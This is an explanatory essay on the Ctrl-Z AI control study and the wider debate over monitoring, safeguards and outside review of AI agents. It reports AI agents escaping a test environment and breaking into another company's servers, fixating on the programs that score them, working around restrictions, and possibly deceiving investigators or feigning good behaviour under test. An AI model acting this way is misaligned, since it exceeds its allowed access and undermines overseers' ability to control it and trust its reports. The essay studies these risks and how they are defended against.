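# The Ctrl-Z study and what the first control experiments on AI agents showed

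## What the Ctrl-Z study asked and what kind of answer it gave

*Ctrl-Z* is a study of AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks in many steps using tools such as a command line or a web browser. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published it in April 2025. Its researchers wanted to know whether people could avoid serious harm while getting useful work from an agent that was working against them. They were the first to run that experiment on agents. In their tests, they made an agent act against its operator and found that safeguards greatly reduced the harm it did, while modestly reducing the amount of useful work done.

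This discussion is about what that finding means. It leaves out the safeguards and the ways of beating them, which readers don't need because the harder disagreements are about what an experiment of this kind can establish.

### Why agents are hard to supervise

The first AI models that most people used were chatbots, which *Trustworthy agents in practice*, by Claude's maker Anthropic, calls "simple question-and-answer machines". A chatbot answers a question, and the user can read the answer before acting on it. An agent carries out tasks itself, writing and running code, managing files, and working across several applications before anyone looks at the result. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AISI, 2026), more than 100 contributors from 13 countries agreed on a definition of an agent as a system that plans, adapts and acts on its surroundings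 "with little to no human oversight".

Checking every step, the obvious remedy, can miss a harmful plan made up of harmless-looking steps. Suppose an agent that prepares reports for a company opens a folder of customer records, makes a copy, and later uploads a file to an outside address. Agents do each of these things every day for good reasons, but in that order, and with that folder, they amount to theft. *AgentHazard* (2026), a collection of test tasks for agents that operate a computer, concentrates on cases where the harm lies in a "composition of locally plausible actions". Earlier tests mostly measured whether an agent finished its job, or probed one narrow security weakness at a time, so they provided little evidence about whole sequences of actions.

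The other trouble is the number of steps. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user for permission before it acts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the whole plans Claude shows them. Some of that gap must arise because plans are more a matter of taste than single commands are, but it also fits the idea that people use their judgment when they can see what a request is for and otherwise just click to approve it.

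Anthropic then tested this directly. It had 1,053 paid professional testers do a coding task, and partway through each session one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had none of their own work at risk, which may have made them careless. Anthropic also had a product reason to publish the result, since it was replacing the permission requests with an automatic check. But neither of these easily explains the fall from 17% to 5%.

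Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes Anthropic's analysis of millions of interactions and gives a more favorable picture of human supervisors. Experienced users stopped checking each action and let the agent run, for more than forty minutes in the longest sessions, but they also interrupted it more often when something seemed unusual. This is a sensible way to supervise a competent assistant that sometimes makes mistakes, but it helps much less in the customer-records case, where nothing looks unusual until somebody considers the steps together.

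### Alignment and control

A bank vets cashiers before hiring them so that it employs people who won't steal. It also counts the till at the end of the day to protect its money in case it misjudged someone. Neither check makes the other pointless, and an honest cashier has no reason to take the count as an insult.

Alignment, the AI safety counterpart of vetting, means making a model that does not try to do things its developers and users would object to. AI control, the counterpart of the till count, means preventing serious harm even if a model does try to cause it. CSET, a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, similarly describes alignment as being about whether agents attempt unwanted behaviour, and control as being about whether they succeed. Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*, an early statement of the idea, presents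 the two as separate lines of defence, so a model could deliberately cause a catastrophe only if both failed.

The word "control" also has a looser meaning. Singapore AISI uses it for any monitoring of a finished system, with intervention where needed to keep the system behaving as desired. That would include a program that catches an agent's honest mistakes. Redwood Research, on its *AI Control* page, applies the word only to an AI that could do no damage even if its aims were badly at odds with those of the people it works for. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, uses its textbook to distinguish control from most safety tests, which allow for a model that errs or pursues the wrong goal but not for one that actively works to get round the safety measures.

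CSET considers control most urgent where an agent with unwanted goals could do severe damage. Its first example is AI companies, which use agents in their own research and development. These agents work on later AI systems, and perhaps on safeguards.

### A conditional result

CeSIA classifies tests of AI models by what they measure. A capability test measures what a model can do. A propensity test measures what it tends to do when left to itself. A control test measures whether safeguards work when a model tries to defeat them.

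Ctrl-Z is a control test. The researchers made an agent act against its operator and measured how much harm got through, because waiting for an agent to do this on its own might have taken a very long time. A bank could do the same by hiring an actor to play a thieving cashier on a hundred evenings. If the cash count exposes the actor on 95 of them, the bank has learned how well its count catches this kind of theft, but nothing about how honest its staff are.

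The answer is therefore conditional: *if* an agent attacks, how often does the attack succeed? The link to the risk that an operator actually runs is a multiplication:

chance of harm in a task = (chance that the agent attacks) × (chance that an attack succeeds)

A control experiment estimates only the share of attacks that get past the safeguards. Suppose a company's agents do a million tasks a year, behind safeguards that let 5% of attacks through. If agents attack in one task out of a hundred, the company faces 10,000 attacks a year, and 500 of them succeed. If they attack in one task out of a million, it faces about one attack a year and should expect a successful one every twenty years. The experiment behind the 5% is the same in both cases, so it doesn't prove that agents are dangerous or that they are safe.

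Researchers can test whether a model is *able* to defeat a safeguard by setting it to the task and giving it every encouragement. It is much harder to find out whether the model would ever try, because that depends on how it would behave in situations nobody has staged yet, and a model with something to hide would have reason to behave well while people were looking. Redwood Research says the main attraction of control is that it can be evaluated through a model's capability, without measuring its propensity. The approach has gained a following. Arb Research's third annual review of technical work on AI safety, which introduces the control agenda as conditional with the words "If we assume", listed 22 outputs on control for the year to November 2025.

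In Ctrl-Z, the safeguards greatly reduced harm but did not eliminate it. The overall risk therefore still depends on how likely a model is to attack, which the study assumed and did not measure. That likelihood would not matter if the safeguards stopped every attack.

A safeguard helps only if an agent attacks, but it reduces useful work every day, even when agents behave well. Whether a "modest" loss is worth accepting depends again on how often agents attack and how bad a successful attack would be.

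The result is also specific to the models, tasks and safeguards in the study, and all the models existed by April 2025. A more capable agent might do better against the same safeguards, and a different kind of task might offer more ways to hide harmful actions. Singapore AISI warns that test results for agents may depend substantially on how the test is set up, and asks evaluators to record the system version, the environment, the task, how they drew out the model's abilities, and what they counted as success.

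The strength of the attack is also part of the set-up. Singapore AISI points out that the worst behaviour testers manage to produce is only a lower bound on the worst a model could do. In the bank example, the result depends on the actor's skill, because a clumsy actor will make any till count look excellent.

### Monitors, misses and false alarms

Much of the later argument depends on whether a monitor notices an attack. A monitor is a person or program that reviews what an agent does and raises an alarm. Its errors are either misses, where it fails to flag a harmful act, or false alarms, where it flags a harmless one.

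Anthropic's experiment counted how many dangerous commands human testers and an automatic check each missed. The 1,053 testers missed 910 between them, and the check missed 116 from the same set. More surprisingly, the testers stopped only six of the commands that the check missed. A second monitor adds little if it mostly catches what the first one catches, and here the two together would still have missed 110.

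A low miss rate alone doesn't make a monitor useful, because a monitor that flagged every action would miss nothing but be unusable. Stricter monitors generally miss less but raise more false alarms, which take up people's time. If an agent system performs 10,000 harmless actions a day and its monitor wrongly flags 1% of them, people have to answer 100 false alarms a day. They are liable to the same fatigue as the testers who had already seen fifty requests.

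Misses are also hard to count outside an experiment, because nobody noticed them. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, ran into this problem when it built a monitor to find models cheating in its tests. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then checked it against examples of cheating that staff had found by hand, but it still presented its totals as lower bounds. Control experiments have the underrated advantage of mostly avoiding this problem. The researchers arranged the attacks, so they know where each one is and can say exactly how many the monitor missed.

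The drawback is that the attacks are artificial. Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI models, inserted made-up attacks into real coding sessions to test Anthropic's automatic check. After Anthropic strengthened the check, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warned readers not to take the 7% as the miss rate in real use, since the attacks were designed to find the check's weak spots and were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. The real miss rate could be lower, because real misbehaviour may be cruder and easier to catch, or higher, because it may take a form that the test's designers never thought of.

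### Where readers of the result disagree

Experts draw different conclusions from results like this one. For UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, researchers interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, academia and non-profit groups. The experts disagreed about, among other things, whether monitoring an AI's actions, together with control, will be enough to prevent harm. Four questions underlie this disagreement.

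Ctrl-Z left open one of the two factors in the multiplication, which is whether agents cause harm without anyone telling them to. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) treats ability and motive separately, and concludes that agents inside four large AI companies plausibly had enough of both to begin a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The incidents of 2026 also provide some evidence.

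The experts in the UK AISI interviews disagreed about how much one can learn about real use from scenarios staged to bring out bad behaviour. Redwood Research has since turned to tests under conditions closer to those in which companies use agents, a sign that its own researchers saw room for improvement.

Do overseers notice in time? Overseers who miss nothing and raise no false alarms still do little good if the alarm comes after customer records have leaked. Some harms take a single step, and a person who reads the alarm the next morning can only deal with the damage.

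According to UK AISI, current oversight methods largely work well on today's systems, but they depend on properties of those systems that developers may not preserve, such as reasoning in text that people can read. The institute lists more than twenty ways oversight could get worse and judges that the newer methods are not yet mature enough to compensate.

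## The case for safeguards that do not depend on trusting the agent

Supporters of control point out that developers already give agents important work without being able to check the agents' motives. Developers can at least build safeguards that should hold even if the motives are bad, and can test those safeguards now.

### Motives that nobody can check

Suppose a company thinks there is a 1 in 20 chance that its new model is only pretending to be well behaved, and it gives the model a hundred tests. An honest model would pass them all, but so would a pretender that can tell when it is being tested, so the company should still put the chance at 1 in 20 if the model passes. Real pretenders would probably slip up sometimes, so real tests do provide some evidence. But Redwood Research argued in 2024 that no existing technique could rule out this kind of pretence in a capable model. In July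 2026 Singapore AISI reported that models can now often detect that they are in a test, which makes the results harder to trust.

Developers are already using AI agents without waiting for a solution. According to Singapore AISI, they use their most capable models internally first, without outside oversight, and in 2026 they are using them to develop new models and automate safety testing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI alone monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions in five months.

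A cautious company could refuse to use any agent it can't vouch for, but it would lose a lot of useful work while its competitors kept using them. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, use the term "safety tax" for what developers give up to make a system safe. Their extreme example is a rule against building anything more capable than the AI systems of 2010. Those systems couldn't cause a catastrophe, but the tax would be so high that many developers would refuse to follow the rule.

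### Testing the safeguards instead

Redwood Research gives an example from corporate security that is similar to the bank's till count. A careful company can't make sure that all its employees are loyal, so it limits the damage that any of them could do.

Google DeepMind has adopted this way of thinking for the agents it uses internally. Kahn (2026), in *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI*, describes a plan that treats agents as possible rogue insiders and accepts that developers may never fully solve alignment. Rohin Shah and Four Flynn, who lead the company's work on AI safety and on security, prefer a gentler comparison. In *Securing the future of AI agents* (2026), they liken the safeguards to a driving instructor's second set of controls, which lets the instructor trust the student but still reach the brake. Neither comparison is exact, and Shah told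 Kahn that AI is "systematically different from humans". An agent could act much faster and at a much larger scale than one rogue employee.

These safeguards have the practical advantage that a company can measure how well they work. Shah and Flynn track the share of agents' activity that the monitors cover, the share of misbehaviour that they catch, and the time it takes to respond. If monitors cover 99% of activity and catch 90% of the misbehaviour in it, they catch about 89% of all misbehaviour, assuming agents misbehave no more often in the unmonitored 1%. An agent that knows which activity is unmonitored would probably misbehave more often there, and the monitors would then catch a smaller share.

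Testers play the attacker to find out how much a monitor would catch. Redwood Research thinks they have some advantages over a real attacker, because they can learn from failed attempts and try again, whereas an agent that fails may get caught. Even so, if a test put the chance of catastrophe below 1% for a model that was working against its developer, Redwood's researchers would guess that the true figure was between 5% and 20%, because the testers might have missed the best attacks or misjudged the model's abilities. An estimate that uncertain gives little reassurance about a catastrophe, but developers have no estimate even that good of a model's motives.

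### What the safeguards buy

In the multiplication of attack rate by success rate, suppose that the agent attacks in 1 task out of 100 and that every attack would succeed if there were no safeguards. Safeguards that stop 90% of attacks reduce the chance of harm from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000:

1/100 × 1/10 = 1/1,000

Safeguards that stop only 50% leave it at 1 in 200:

1/100 × 1/2 = 1/200

Better alignment could reduce the risk by the same amount. If training made attacks ten times rarer, the chance of harm would also fall to 1 in 1,000, even without safeguards. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report uses a similar multiplication with more factors, which *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains.

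The chance of harm can't be more than the chance that an attack succeeds, because the chance of an attack can't be more than 1. A company that knows its safeguards stop 90% of attacks therefore knows that the chance of harm in any task is at most 1 in 10. This is a weak guarantee, but it holds even if the agent attacks every time, so the company doesn't have to assume anything about the agent's motives.

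Safeguards become more useful if the company stops using an agent after catching it in an attack. Redwood Research counts a catch as a success because a company with proof of a serious problem is much more likely to shut the model down until it has a credible solution. Suppose every attack either succeeds unnoticed or gets the agent caught, and the company withdraws the agent at the first catch. The 90% safeguards then have a 9 in 10 chance of catching the first attack, in which case no attack ever succeeds. The table shows how much difference withdrawing the agent makes over a million tasks, with attacks in 1 task out of 100.

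| Share of attacks stopped | Successful attacks if the agent stays in use | Chance of any successful attack if the company withdraws the agent at the first catch |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 1 in 2 |

Raising the share of attacks that the safeguards stop from 50% to 90% cuts successful attacks by a factor of five. Withdrawing the agent reduces them far more, at least with this many tasks.

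### When the two factors move together

These calculations assume that an attack's chance of success is fixed and that testing can measure it. But an agent would choose when to attack, and it may choose different moments than the testers did. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* that an AI goes rogue when its best option for doing so looks better to it than its best option for behaving, and that this comparison depends partly on its chance of success. Safeguards that stop 90% of attacks on average might stop only half of them on some kinds of task. If the agent can tell which tasks those are and saves its attacks for them, the chance of harm is 1 in 200, while the company believes it is 1 in 1,000.

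Better safeguards may reduce the number of attacks as well as the share that succeed, because an agent that expects to fail has less reason to try. If raising the share of attacks stopped from 50% to 90% also halved the number of attacks, the chance of harm would fall from 1 in 200 to 1 in 2,000. Carlsmith thinks this deterrence could matter even for very capable systems that safeguards can't fully contain.

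Capability is the more worrying link, because a more capable agent may be likelier both to try and to succeed. Suppose a company can't tell which of two kinds of model it has, and thinks them equally likely. The weaker kind attacks in 0.1% of tasks and succeeds 1% of the time. The stronger kind attacks in 1.9% of tasks and succeeds 19% of the time. Averaging the chance of harm for each kind gives about 1 in 550, and nearly all of that risk comes from the stronger kind. Multiplying the average attack rate of 1% by the average success rate of 10% would understate the risk, at 1 in 1,000. Carlsmith accordingly thinks that restricting what an AI can do is most promising for earlier systems, and that by the time developers build superintelligence they will probably also need a mature way to give it safe motives.

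Combining several safeguards raises a similar problem. Dung and Mai imagine ten safety techniques that each fail one time in ten, with harm only if all ten fail together. That happens one time in ten billion if the failures are independent, but one time in ten if all the techniques always fail in the same circumstances, in which case using ten is no safer than using one.

They then looked at seven methods of alignment and tentatively concluded that many of the methods' weaknesses overlap. They left monitoring out of the comparison but thought it promising as an extra layer because it works so differently. This may be the best technical argument for control. A developer that already has several ways of training a model to behave may gain more from a mediocre safeguard outside the model than from another good training method, if the safeguard fails for different reasons than the training does.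 The developer has to confirm this, however, because in Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, the human testers also missed nearly everything that the automatic check missed.

### What the Singapore Consensus says about control

The 2026 Singapore Consensus makes control one of its four areas of research, alongside assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and preparing society for failures. Singapore AISI presents the four as layers of defence, with control covering systems that developers have already built. The contributors made preparing society a separate area only in 2026, after a growing number of incidents had shown that efforts to prevent harm weren't enough.

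They describe monitoring and intervention as simple to add, "highly useful for building safer systems", and already present in nearly all leading AI systems, though some developers apply them more rigorously than others. But monitors make mistakes, and a determined adversary can defeat them. Developers also increasingly use AI systems to oversee other AI systems, and nobody has verified that the overseers are aligned. This weakens the case for control more than monitors' ordinary mistakes do, because a safeguard that relies on a second model's good motives still depends on trust.

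Singapore AISI also warns of "safetywashing", using safety to justify research that brings no overall gain in safety. Developers could use better oversight methods to build systems too capable for people to monitor reliably. The contributors did not all agree on how to rank the research topics, so the document supports the view that control deserves serious work, but not that it should come before alignment.

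### The same safeguards without scheming machines

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor don't expect AI to turn on its developers. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is above zero. They still want most of the protection to come from outside the model.

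They object both to relying on alignment and leaving safety decisions to the AI, and to having a person approve every action. If a person must approve everything, they expect that the person will stop checking carefully or that the product will lose out to a cheaper, less safe one. The Claude Code users who approved 97% of permission requests suggest that they are right about the careless approval. Between these extremes, they see many methods that engineers already use on other complex systems, such as audits, monitoring, limits on access, and designs that return to a safe state when something breaks.

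Narayanan and Kapoor look outside the model mainly because a model often has too little information to determine whether its actions are harmful. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for a marketing campaign or a scam. A mail filter may still catch the scam, because it checks incoming mail for suspicious patterns. This argument concerns people who misuse AI, but they think the same defences would also protect against a misaligned model.

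Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Redwood Research about how clever the adversary might be. They expect a badly designed system to fail early and be redesigned, because organisations try a new system on minor jobs before they trust it with major ones. A system that was only pretending to behave well would do the minor jobs perfectly. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise this possibility but regard deception as an engineering problem, and they point out that developers can examine a model's internals and use AI to help detect it. Their confidence also depends on a prediction that AI won't become meaningfully more capable than people assisted by AI. Progress since April 2025 has made that prediction look less reliable, though a company would still want audits and limits on access if it proved wrong.

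Google DeepMind's experience supports the engineering argument. Shah and Flynn report that a prototype monitor reviewed a million coding tasks, and that most of what it flagged came from agents that had misunderstood an instruction or were too eager to finish the job. The findings helped the company build a live monitor for one of its agents, which lets staff respond to problems such as accidental data deletion. Safeguards can therefore be useful even if no agent ever attacks. They may be less useful against a careful adversary, because a monitor that catches clumsy mistakes won't necessarily catch an agent that is trying to look normal.

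### Whether safeguards breed complacency

Jan Kulveit objects in *AI control may increase existential risk* (2025) that if safeguards prevent small disasters, people may not prepare for a large one. He gives the example of a dam that can hold back the floods that come every year or every ten years, but not the one that comes every fifty. People feel safe and build houses by the river, so the big flood does more damage than it would have without the dam.

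Kulveit expects a medium-sized AI accident to make governments and the public take the danger seriously, much as fatal crashes led to the regulation of aviation. An accident that a company's safeguards prevented would not have that effect. The company would have a strong incentive to play it down, and Kulveit imagines a bland announcement that the safety systems had worked as designed.

A commenter replied that people who look for misbehaviour are more likely to find evidence of it. Some of the worst things an agent might do, such as quietly sabotaging a company's research, would never cause a public accident. The commenter argued that in those cases, if no one inside the company catches the problem, no one will. I find no good answer to this in Kulveit's response, which expresses distrust of the whole method of listing ways things might go wrong.

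Kulveit makes a stronger point about who gets to see the evidence. A safety team can catch an agent misbehaving without the public learning of it, and Kulveit doubts that any company would shut down a model because of such a discovery. Companies have at least published some of what they found. *How we monitor internal coding agents*, a March 2026 post by an OpenAI researcher, disclosed that the company's agents had sometimes worked around restrictions and that its monitors had detected no sabotage or scheming. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that about 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts in five months, many of them in deliberate tests. The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported separately, along with others they might have missed.

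Monitoring does produce evidence, and some of it reaches outsiders, but OpenAI chose what to publish. The objection is therefore a better argument for requiring companies to disclose what they catch than for having them catch less. It also matters because the most encouraging numbers in the table depend on a company withdrawing its agent after the first catch, instead of playing down the problem and keeping the agent running.

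## The case that safeguards around the agent are not enough

A company that withdraws an agent after catching it in an attack will soon want a replacement. Unless the company changes how it trains its agents, the replacement may well have the same motives and be better at acting on them. Some researchers therefore want developers to find out where bad motives come from. Others think that control research focuses on the wrong danger, or that developers shouldn't be the ones to judge their own safeguards.

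### Finding the source of the motives

In July 2026, AI agents escaped from an OpenAI test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, was one of three outside researchers who looked into the incident. She told Axios in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* that focusing only on securing test environments is a "losing battle". A company can fix the security holes it knows about, but in six months its agents will be much more capable, and if their motives haven't changed, they will try their hardest to find new holes.

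Suppose agents attack in one task out of a thousand and the safeguards stop 99% of attacks, so one task in 100,000 ends in harm. If the next model gets past the same safeguards ten times as often, the company has to make them ten times better to keep the risk the same, and it may have to do so again for the model after that. Making attacks rarer would reduce the risk however capable the model was, as long as later training didn't bring back the motive to attack.

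The motive may well come from training. Developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and whatever behavior earned a high score is strengthened. If an automatic scorer gives a faked result a high score, the training strengthens faking. Cotra was surprised by how obsessively the agents in the July incident thought about the program that would score them. This kind of training could have caused that obsession, but that is a guess until somebody examines the training.

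METR wants companies to log incidents like this systematically and independent researchers to lead the investigations of the worst ones, or at least review them in depth. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, investigators would need to establish which models took part, which safeguards were running, and how the agent's reasoning changed during the incident. They would also look for attempts to deceive people and for collusion between copies of a model, and ask whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances.

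Then they would try to trace the behaviour to its cause. They would look for particular reinforcement learning runs that had rewarded it, and check whether it had appeared suddenly. They would also judge whether the developer's planned fix would remove the cause. For instance, adding examples of honest work to the training might achieve very little if thousands of other training tasks still rewarded cheating.

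Investigating such behaviour would take far more access than outsiders normally get. Investigators would have to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. They would need complete transcripts or the original test environments, interviews with staff, and permission to search the training data with an AI classifier for earlier cases of the same behaviour. For the most thorough investigations, METR suggests removing part of the training data to see how it affected the behaviour. It expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, though a narrower one could give the public the basic facts sooner.

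The investigation at OpenAI was much smaller. Cotra, her METR colleague Hjalmar Wijk, and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, had six days on OpenAI's premises. According to Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning and arranged conversations with staff. Almost all the data came from a single week. The agreement covered only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, and excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards and of OpenAI's planned remedies.

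The investigation also excluded what had happened during training. OpenAI has said that agents were using unauthorised message boards in training as early as May, which is probably where a search for the cause would start. The investigators also couldn't question the main model. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the investigation quotes OpenAI as saying it had deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access to it. The three investigators could describe what the agents did and the reasons the agents gave, but they had little chance of finding out how training had produced the agents' motives.

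Control researchers can agree with nearly all of this. Cotra objects to relying on secure test environments alone, and investigators depend on good records of what agents did. METR argued in an October 2026 *Updates* post that companies should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical infrastructure.

The best reply is that a fix for bad motives is very hard to check. If a developer removes the training tasks that rewarded cheating and the retrained model passes its tests, that model may have lost the motive to cheat or only become better at recognising tests. Finding out which could take a long time, and the developer needs safeguards until then.

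### Safety research that only looks right

The writer John Wentworth raised a more basic objection in *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), published three months before Ctrl-Z. He argues that control deals with a small part of the danger, because it concerns only *scheming*, in which an AI deliberately works against its developers, and only in the first AI systems capable enough to transform research.

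In Wentworth's picture, AI systems roughly as capable as people arrive first and can greatly speed up research. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, arrives later, and he expects it to kill or permanently disempower humanity unless somebody solves some hard technical problems beforehand. As he understands it, supporters of control hope to use the earlier systems to solve those problems. If so, keeping the earlier systems from doing damage isn't enough, because their research also has to be right.

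He expects much of it to be "slop", work that looks fine at first glance but isn't. For example, a team might ask an AI how to align a superintelligence and receive a long, fluent proposal with a serious mistake in it. The team can't test the proposal on a superintelligence without taking the risk it wants to avoid. It finds no mistake and announces that it has solved the problem, and the company goes ahead. A monitor would have had nothing to flag, because the AI never attacked anybody.

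Some obvious precautions might not help. The team could ask the AI to criticise its own proposal, but Wentworth thinks it is easier to find arguments that sound good to a particular group of researchers than to solve the problem. An AI too eager to please might find clever reasons why the team's favourite idea will work. Researchers might examine the model's internals and correctly conclude that it isn't scheming, but they still wouldn't know whether its proposal was correct.

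In the replies to Wentworth's post, Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, called this a reasonable account of control's main limitations. But he didn't think it justified giving control less than about 20% of all safety research effort. He thought it was clearly worth stopping early systems from escaping or sabotaging research on a large scale. He also counted getting useful research out of a scheming AI as part of control, although Redwood had mostly studied how to prevent sudden catastrophes because that was technically simpler.

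Eight months later Wentworth replied that neither of them had really argued the main point. He thinks scheming in early systems is either unlikely or easy to fix compared with the other problems, and Shlegeris thinks the opposite. That seems a fair description of the exchange.

Another commenter assigned made-up risks to Wentworth's two stages: a 10% chance of catastrophe from the early systems and a 99% chance from superintelligence. In this example, an extra billion dollars for control halves the early risk to 5%, while the same money for alignment reduces the later risk to 98%. The commenter concluded that both are very good uses of money. The middle column of the table shows the result. The last column shows what would happen if the later risk were also 10% and the alignment spending halved it.

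| Extra spending | Chance of surviving both stages, later risk 99% | Chance of surviving both stages, later risk 10% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9% | 81% |
| $1 billion on control | 0.95% | 85.5% |
| $1 billion on alignment | 1.8% | 85.5% |

The commenter's numbers justify funding control, but they also support Wentworth's ranking of alignment above control. Alignment adds 0.9 percentage points and control adds 0.05, so money spent on alignment does eighteen times as much good. If the later risk were 10%, the two would be equally valuable. Someone who doubts that superintelligence is nearly certain to end in disaster therefore has much less reason to accept Wentworth's ranking.

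Wentworth's assumption that nobody will notice the flawed research is also open to question. One commenter suggested testing AI on problems whose answers people can check, such as long-standing puzzles in physics or biology. Wentworth replied that the same AI could make real breakthroughs on those problems and still produce slop about alignment. He argued that when answers are hard to check, training will favour work that appeals to the predictable biases of the people scoring it.

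The investigators at OpenAI faced a mild version of this problem. They had more than 70,000 messages and files to review in six days, so they relied heavily on AI agents, including one that had taken part in the hack. Cotra told Axios that they didn't believe this agent had deceived them, but couldn't confirm it. Greenblatt semi-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation". Safeguards against sabotage would have addressed the worry about deception, but an honest agent could still have misread the messages.

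One commenter replied more hopefully that the early systems might not have to solve the alignment of superintelligence if they could help people build trustworthy AI that was somewhat better than humans at safety research. People could then hand the harder problems to that AI. This goal is less ambitious, but somebody would still have to decide whether the new AI deserved trust, and that judgment would also be hard to check.

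Others worried that companies would use controlled AI to build superintelligence faster, leaving safety research as far behind as before. Shlegeris answered that this objection applies to almost anything that gives developers more options, and that control "isn't a complete game plan". His answer leaves the problem unsolved, but it means that a study like Ctrl-Z doesn't have to show that control is a complete plan. A company that uses agents today has good reason to want safeguards even if Wentworth is right about where most of the danger lies. But it can't treat a low rate of successful attacks as evidence that its agents' safety research is sound.

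### Who should judge the safeguards

Helen Toner, who directs CSET and used to sit on OpenAI's board, points out in a *Fortune* commentary that the public knows about the Hugging Face incident only because the two companies chose to disclose it (Toner, 2026). No existing policy on the risks of advanced models would have required them to tell even the government. The tests that the US government had begun to expect cover models that a company is about to release, but not those it uses only internally.

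Toner would start by running the same tests regularly, perhaps every quarter, on a company's best internal models. In the longer run, she suggests borrowing from banking, where teams of regulators called "resident examiners" work inside the offices of major banks and review the banks' own checks.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It said it wanted to be accountable to the public but couldn't publish everything, because some of the information would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators who can see that information can at least publish their conclusions.

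Dmytro Syzov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, describes the terms of METR's arrangement with Anthropic. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and details of how it designs its models. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

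Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised such an arrangement a month earlier and named METR as an example. The blogger SE Gyges rejected the idea at the time in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), objecting mainly that METR isn't independent of Anthropic.

METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify it. METR takes no payment from the companies, but its website confirms that they give it tokens, the units in which they sell use of their models. Gyges adds that METR received ten million dollars through a programme funded by Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects the money was always meant for METR, but admits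 having no proof.

Gyges also thinks METR has far too few people for the job. A lesser objection is that the arrangement isn't real regulation. Bank examiners work for the government and have legal authority, whereas Anthropic can take back any authority METR's researchers have, and the researchers know the company can ask them to leave.

In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR stated that it had not meant to claim it was "providing meaningful oversight or accountability" and that people should not consider it to have audited GPT-4 or Claude. Its work has grown a great deal since then, but its authority still comes from agreements with AI companies.

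METR has also disclosed how weak one of those agreements was. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explained in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they had worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and that Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But even an unused veto can affect a review, because reviewers know the public may never read it if it is too harsh.

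The terms had improved by the following month. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied extensive non-public data. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether any findings depended heavily on the redacted material. METR made a similar disclosure about its work at OpenAI, stating that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions (reproduced in beSpacific, 2026). One commenter on the LessWrong version still thought OpenAI had "broad editorial control".

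The best evidence against Gyges is that METR has criticised Anthropic in public. Anthropic had argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe from automating research. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the report of February 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported that claim. A group too friendly to find fault would hardly have published this. The review doesn't show that METR would be equally frank if the stakes were higher, but it is stronger evidence than suspicion about friendships.

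Preparing for outside review also led Anthropic to find a case it had missed. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic reports that it searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had reached real computer systems during tests, and found three. While collecting transcripts to share with METR, its staff found a fourth case in a set that the search had overlooked.

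But the same episode also supports Gyges's complaint about numbers. METR has about 35 employees, and Anthropic has thousands. After finding the fourth case, Anthropic widened its search to 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. If METR's six researchers spent one minute on each flagged transcript, they would need almost thirteen years of full-time work. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, which should pay for more people, but no plausible number of people could read everything. Outside evaluators will have to work from samples or rely on AI, and using AI reviewers again raises the question of whom to trust.

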